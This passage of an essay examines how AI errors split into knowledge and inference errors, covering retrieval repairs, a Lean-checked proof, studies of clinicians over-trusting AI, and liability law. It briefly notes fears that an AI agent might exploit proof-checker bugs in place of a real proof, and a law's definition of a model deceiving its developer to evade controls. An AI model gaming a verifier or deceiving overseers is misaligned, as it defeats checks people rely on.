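| Retriever error | A sensible search did not find the necessary facts | Reword the search and fetch more documents |
| Search error | Bad reasoning led to the wrong search | Make a new plan and search again |

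The error in the last row fits poorly into the division between knowledge and inference errors. The system lacks a fact, but only because it reasoned badly about what to look for. Fetching more documents with the same misguided search would probably not help, so the diagnosis also has to identify why the fact is missing.

Doctor-RAG corrected more failures than rerunning the system did in all six combinations of two models and three search methods, fixing between 12.4% and 22.5% of them. With Qwen3-8B and a standard search method called ReAct, it corrected 21.8% of failures, compared with 12.2% for a rerun.

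But diagnosis did not always help. RAG-Critic, an earlier method, also uses a diagnosis, but then plans and runs a new attempt from the start. It did worse than a plain rerun in four of the six combinations.

Doctor-RAG's advantage may not come entirely from its diagnoses. It also keeps the good part of the failed attempt and sometimes fetches more documents, and both could help even when the diagnosis is wrong. Its total includes format errors, in which the system already had the right answer. Comparing Doctor-RAG with the same repairs assigned at random would measure what the diagnosis contributes.

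Lee and colleagues trained a model to make a similar choice for itself. Their program, FLyBy, teaches Qwen3-4B to reason first and send a stronger model a short question when it gets stuck. The stronger model never sees the original problem. The researchers tested FLyBy on 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B usually got wrong, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

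| Version of Qwen3-4B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 21.2% |
| More reinforcement learning on reasoning | 21.6% |
| One question to a stronger model before reasoning | 34.1% |
| FLyBy | 46.0% |

More training on reasoning alone barely helped with these problems. Part of FLyBy's lead over the version that asked before reasoning comes from training, because that version used the original model.

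In a closer test, the researchers took the moments when FLyBy chose to ask for help, then let it ask in one branch and made it keep thinking in another. Asking raised the chance of a right answer by 5.3 percentage points on average, while more thinking had essentially no effect. The model's choice to ask therefore predicted the better repair, although in most cases neither repair would have changed the result.

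### How accurate a diagnosis must be

A diagnosis can predict the right repair fairly often and still not be worth making. Consider an invented system with 100 errors, of which 60 are knowledge errors and 40 are inference errors. Its developers can use retrieval or repeated attempts, with these cure rates:

| Repair | Knowledge errors cured | Inference errors cured |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80% | 10% |
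| Repeated attempts | 20% | 50% |

If the developers use retrieval for everything, they cure 48 knowledge errors and 4 inference errors, or 52 in total. If they sort every error correctly and apply the matching repair, they cure 48 and 20, or 68. If they sort each kind of error with accuracy a, the total is:

errors cured = 60 × [0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)] + 40 × [0.5a + 0.1(1 − a)] = 16 + 52a

Sorting with 75% accuracy fixes 55 errors, only three more than using retrieval for everything. Sorting by coin toss fixes 42, ten fewer than using retrieval for everything. If a is the sorting accuracy, sorting fixes more errors than retrieval alone only when 16 + 52a is greater than 52, which requires an accuracy above about 69%.

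The threshold is high because the developers already have a good repair for the most common kind of error. Wrongly sending a knowledge error for repeated attempts loses 0.6 of a cure, while correctly sending an inference error there gains only 0.4. Sorting would have to be about 86% accurate if 80 of the 100 errors were knowledge errors, but 60% would be enough if the errors were evenly split. Lowering all the cure rates in proportion would shrink the benefit of sorting but leave the threshold unchanged.

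Few studies report an accuracy that we can compare with these thresholds. The medical classifier's 81% would be enough in the main example, but that figure is for sorting questions, and nobody knows how well the classifier would sort errors. On a related task, Simhi and colleagues' probes were right at most 70% of the time.

The developers could also skip the diagnosis and try both repairs. Suppose they use retrieval first, then repeated attempts on the 48 errors that remain, and that whether one repair works doesn't depend on whether the other does. They would fix about 72 errors, more than with perfect sorting, but they would have to try 148 repairs instead of 100. In this example, an accurate diagnosis mainly reduces the number of repairs they have to try.

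Trying both repairs only works if someone can tell when the error is fixed. A programmer can check by running tests. But a person who asks whether whale sharks are warm-blooded, and gets "yes" before retrieval and "no" afterwards, still has to find out which answer is right.

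## Who should check, and answer for, each kind of error

Someone who has been told both "yes" and "no" about the whale shark needs help deciding which is right. One proposal is to divide the checking by kind of error, so that nobody has to do all of it. A marine biologist, or whoever maintains the database the system searches, would check the facts. A logician or a program would check the steps, and the person who asked the question would check whether the system misread it.

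### Checking a proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics provides the clearest example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis states that, apart from a known series of exceptions, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½. The function is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers.

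Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People and programs checked different parts of it.

| Part of the proof | Possible fault | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms, which the proof takes as given | An assumption that mathematicians don't accept | A program lists them; people decide whether to accept them |
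| Steps | A conclusion that does not follow | Proof-checking programs |
| Statement of the theorem | It differs from the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used a program to list every axiom the main theorems depend on. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which allows picking an element from any nonempty collection. A mathematician who accepts these three doesn't have to search 17 million lines for a hidden assumption.

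Checking the steps requires trusting the checking software. Lean passes every proof to a small program called the kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found a spate of bugs in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had seen this only when someone asked an agent to try. The communities therefore ran several independently written checkers on Alpöge's proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

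Software also confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. But Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that no program can confirm that this statement means what mathematicians intend. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the formal statement would be false if it didn't exclude those points. If it excluded every zero whose real part is not ½, it would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Every step would be valid, but it would be a proof of a much easier statement, as if someone had misread the problem.

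Experts had already vetted the Mathlib statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. It is therefore unlikely that anyone adjusted the wording to suit the proof. Alpöge's release also contains three new statements about related functions, which people had to read from scratch. Two of them use a "less than" sign to exclude zeros with a real part of 0, and would be false with "less than or equal to".

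Ordinary questions are harder to divide up. Mathematicians can list their axioms, but nobody can list every fact that an answer about whale sharks might rely on. If an answer argued that whale sharks are mammals, that mammals are warm-blooded, and that whale sharks are therefore warm-blooded, Lean would accept the argument because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though whale sharks are fish. Someone would also have to translate the argument into Lean, and could misread it.

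### How often doctors lack the facts

Doctors don't work from a list of axioms either, and medical researchers have spent decades trying to separate gaps in doctors' knowledge from faults in their reasoning. If missing facts caused most diagnostic errors, hospitals would mainly need better reference material and more specialists, whereas if most came from bad reasoning, they would need people to question how doctors reach their conclusions.

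*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) examined 100 errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety caused injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers considered seven nobody's fault. In the other 93, they found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Problems with the doctor's thinking contributed to 74% of cases, and problems with the organisation, such as poor communication, to 65%.

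The most common thinking problem was faulty synthesis, or failing to put the available information together properly. The most frequent single cause was *premature closure*, where a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Faulty knowledge was uncommon. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, put its share at around 3% of the errors in Graber's study.

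These figures suggest that hospitals should concentrate on checking reasoning, but the reviewers knew that each diagnosis was wrong, which may have made the doctors' reasoning look worse. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested this by asking 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out any biases from a list. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong, but only 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis was right. They also failed to agree on which biases were present, and their disagreement was more extreme than that among judges of AI errors. The study shows that people can easily find faulty reasoning once they know a case ended badly. It didn't cover gaps in knowledge, so it doesn't show that Graber's 3% is too low.

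Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, collected more evidence about each error. They gave 88 students eight simulated cases of breathlessness, recorded which test results each student opened, and had them explain every diagnosis without telling them whether it was right. The students got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong. The researchers attributed 16% of these errors to inadequate knowledge and 24% to inadequate skills, such as being unable to read an X-ray.

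Students know less than practising doctors, which probably explains much of the difference from Graber's results. Braun and colleagues also suggest that Graber's reviewers had too little information to recognise some gaps in knowledge, and so attributed the errors to other causes, such as premature closure. For example, a student who never opens a heart scan may not know that the disease requires one, may not realise that it matters in this case, or may have stopped considering the disease. A reviewer who sees only that the scan wasn't opened can't tell which of these happened.

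How an error is labeled can be doubtful even when we have the student's own words. One student saw acid-resistant rods in a blood culture but wrote that they couldn't remember which microbe this indicated (the one that causes tuberculosis). Braun and colleagues classed this as inadequate knowledge, but the student may have learned the fact and failed to recall it.

Knowledge and reasoning also affect each other. Mamede and colleagues randomly assigned 62 trainee doctors to read about certain diseases, then gave them new cases that looked similar but had different diagnoses. The trainees also took a test on the features that distinguish such diseases. The table shows how many of four cases they misdiagnosed as one of the diseases from the experiment's first part.

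| Trainees' knowledge | Had not just read about the disease | Had just read about the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Higher | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Trainees who knew more seemed less likely to jump to a recently seen diagnosis, even though a reviewer might call this mistake a fault in reasoning. The evidence is only suggestive, because the increase in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.06) and the researchers measured the trainees' knowledge instead of assigning it.

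One problem with the proposed division of labour is that whoever checks a medical inference may need to know medicine. In one of Graber's cases, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient whose white blood cell count was high but stable. The patient had a bone marrow disorder, which made the count a poor sign of infection. The reviewers classed the mistake as faulty reasoning, but a logician without medical training could not have caught it.

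### When doctors check an AI system

Subject experts can also miss an AI system's false claims. In a trial reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the loss as 14 to 18 percentage points.

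Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

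One remedy is to show doctors the sources behind an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them an answer with citations from a system based on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians judged whether the citations supported the system's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

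But the citations seemed to do harm when the system was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. They had checked the inference step by judging whether the answer followed from the source, and many then accepted a false conclusion. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers with apparently supportive citations may have been more plausible to begin with.

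Showing the model's reasoning has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

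The researchers suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the detailed reasoning gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the brief output. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so the benefit may have come partly from better advice and from radiologists accepting good advice more readily. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did worst, with 80.0% of their answers matching the model's wrong first choice when its explanation was also wrong.

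Amoei and colleagues propose choosing checkers by a different test, which is whether they make mistakes on different cases from the system they check. In their invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Its doctors get 95 wrong and the model gets 75 wrong. If the two sets of errors were independent, the expected overlap would be:

1,000 × 0.095 × 0.075 ≈ 7 cases

The audit finds 15, about twice as many, so the hospital can't treat the model as an independent check. Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result from software engineering, a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

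A checker can also lose independence after seeing the answer. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model gave all the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. They recommend that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's. That precaution was not enough in Chanda's study, where the physicians had already committed to an answer. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to a second clinician, who has not deferred to either side.

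### Whether the law distinguishes between errors

The main new laws on AI mostly don't distinguish between kinds of error. The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest, because it attaches separate duties to different parts of a high-risk system, such as one used for recruitment. Developers must use data that is relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors. Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and must assign competent people to oversee the system. Developers must design it so that those people can interpret its output, override it and stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much.

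The EU AI Act's duties on data mainly concern knowledge errors, while human oversight could catch errors of any kind. The duty to report a serious incident depends on the harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, and applies whether the cause was a false premise or an invalid step. Developers normally have 15 days to report. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

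The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the software made a knowledge error or an inference error. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect once the claimant has shown that one is likely.

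The kind of error could still matter in some cases under the directive. According to its preamble, information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. If a medical chatbot repeats a false dose from an online handbook, the chatbot's developer might be liable while the handbook's publisher is not. If the chatbot misread a correct handbook, only the developer would be to blame.

American state laws on the largest AI developers focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A wrong drug dose would not normally have to be reported, whatever its cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,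 sets a 72-hour deadline. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

### When each party can blame another

A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. It happened early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. American forces were using Palantir's targeting software, Maven, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

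Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported in June. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

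Different people would have to answer for the error under each explanation. If the intelligence was outdated, the system worked from a false premise, and responsibility would fall on those who maintained the target data. If warnings were ignored, it would fall on whoever received them. If people relied too heavily on AI, it would fall on those who were supposed to check its output, and perhaps on the commanders who decided how quickly they had to work. All three explanations could be true, and without the findings, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed or whether the software contributed at all. The AI Act would not help, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

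Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a normal dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. The patient's record contains only last year's kidney test, which was normal. The developer says the hospital supplied outdated data. The hospital replies that the test was clearly marked with its date, and that the system should not have inferred the patient's present condition from it. Disputes like this are the main argument for making the deployer, here the hospital, answer for an error whatever its cause.

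Both are right, and the sceptical argument from logic makes the dispute worse. The developer can always describe a bad inference as a missing premise, such as "this patient's kidneys have got worse", and say that the hospital should have supplied it. If compensation depended on the kind of error, the patient would have to wait while two better-informed parties argued about it. The hospital chose the system, how to keep its records and who checked the recommendation, and the patient had no say in any of this.

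One objection to making the deployer pay is that it may be unable to prevent the error. A small clinic can't inspect a model's weights and has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. If the clinic always paid, the developer would also have less reason to improve the model. One answer is to let the patient claim from either party and have the two divide the cost afterwards. The Product Liability Directive already does this when several businesses are liable for the same damage, but a hospital that merely uses a product is not normally one of them. Whether the error was one of knowledge or inference would still affect who finally pays, but not whether the patient is compensated.

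Someone has to be responsible for stopping further harm before that argument is settled. Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to name people who can pause an AI tool and who must order a new audit after any sign of danger. In the kidney example, these people could suspend the dosing recommendations before anyone had decided whether the error came from the data or the inference.
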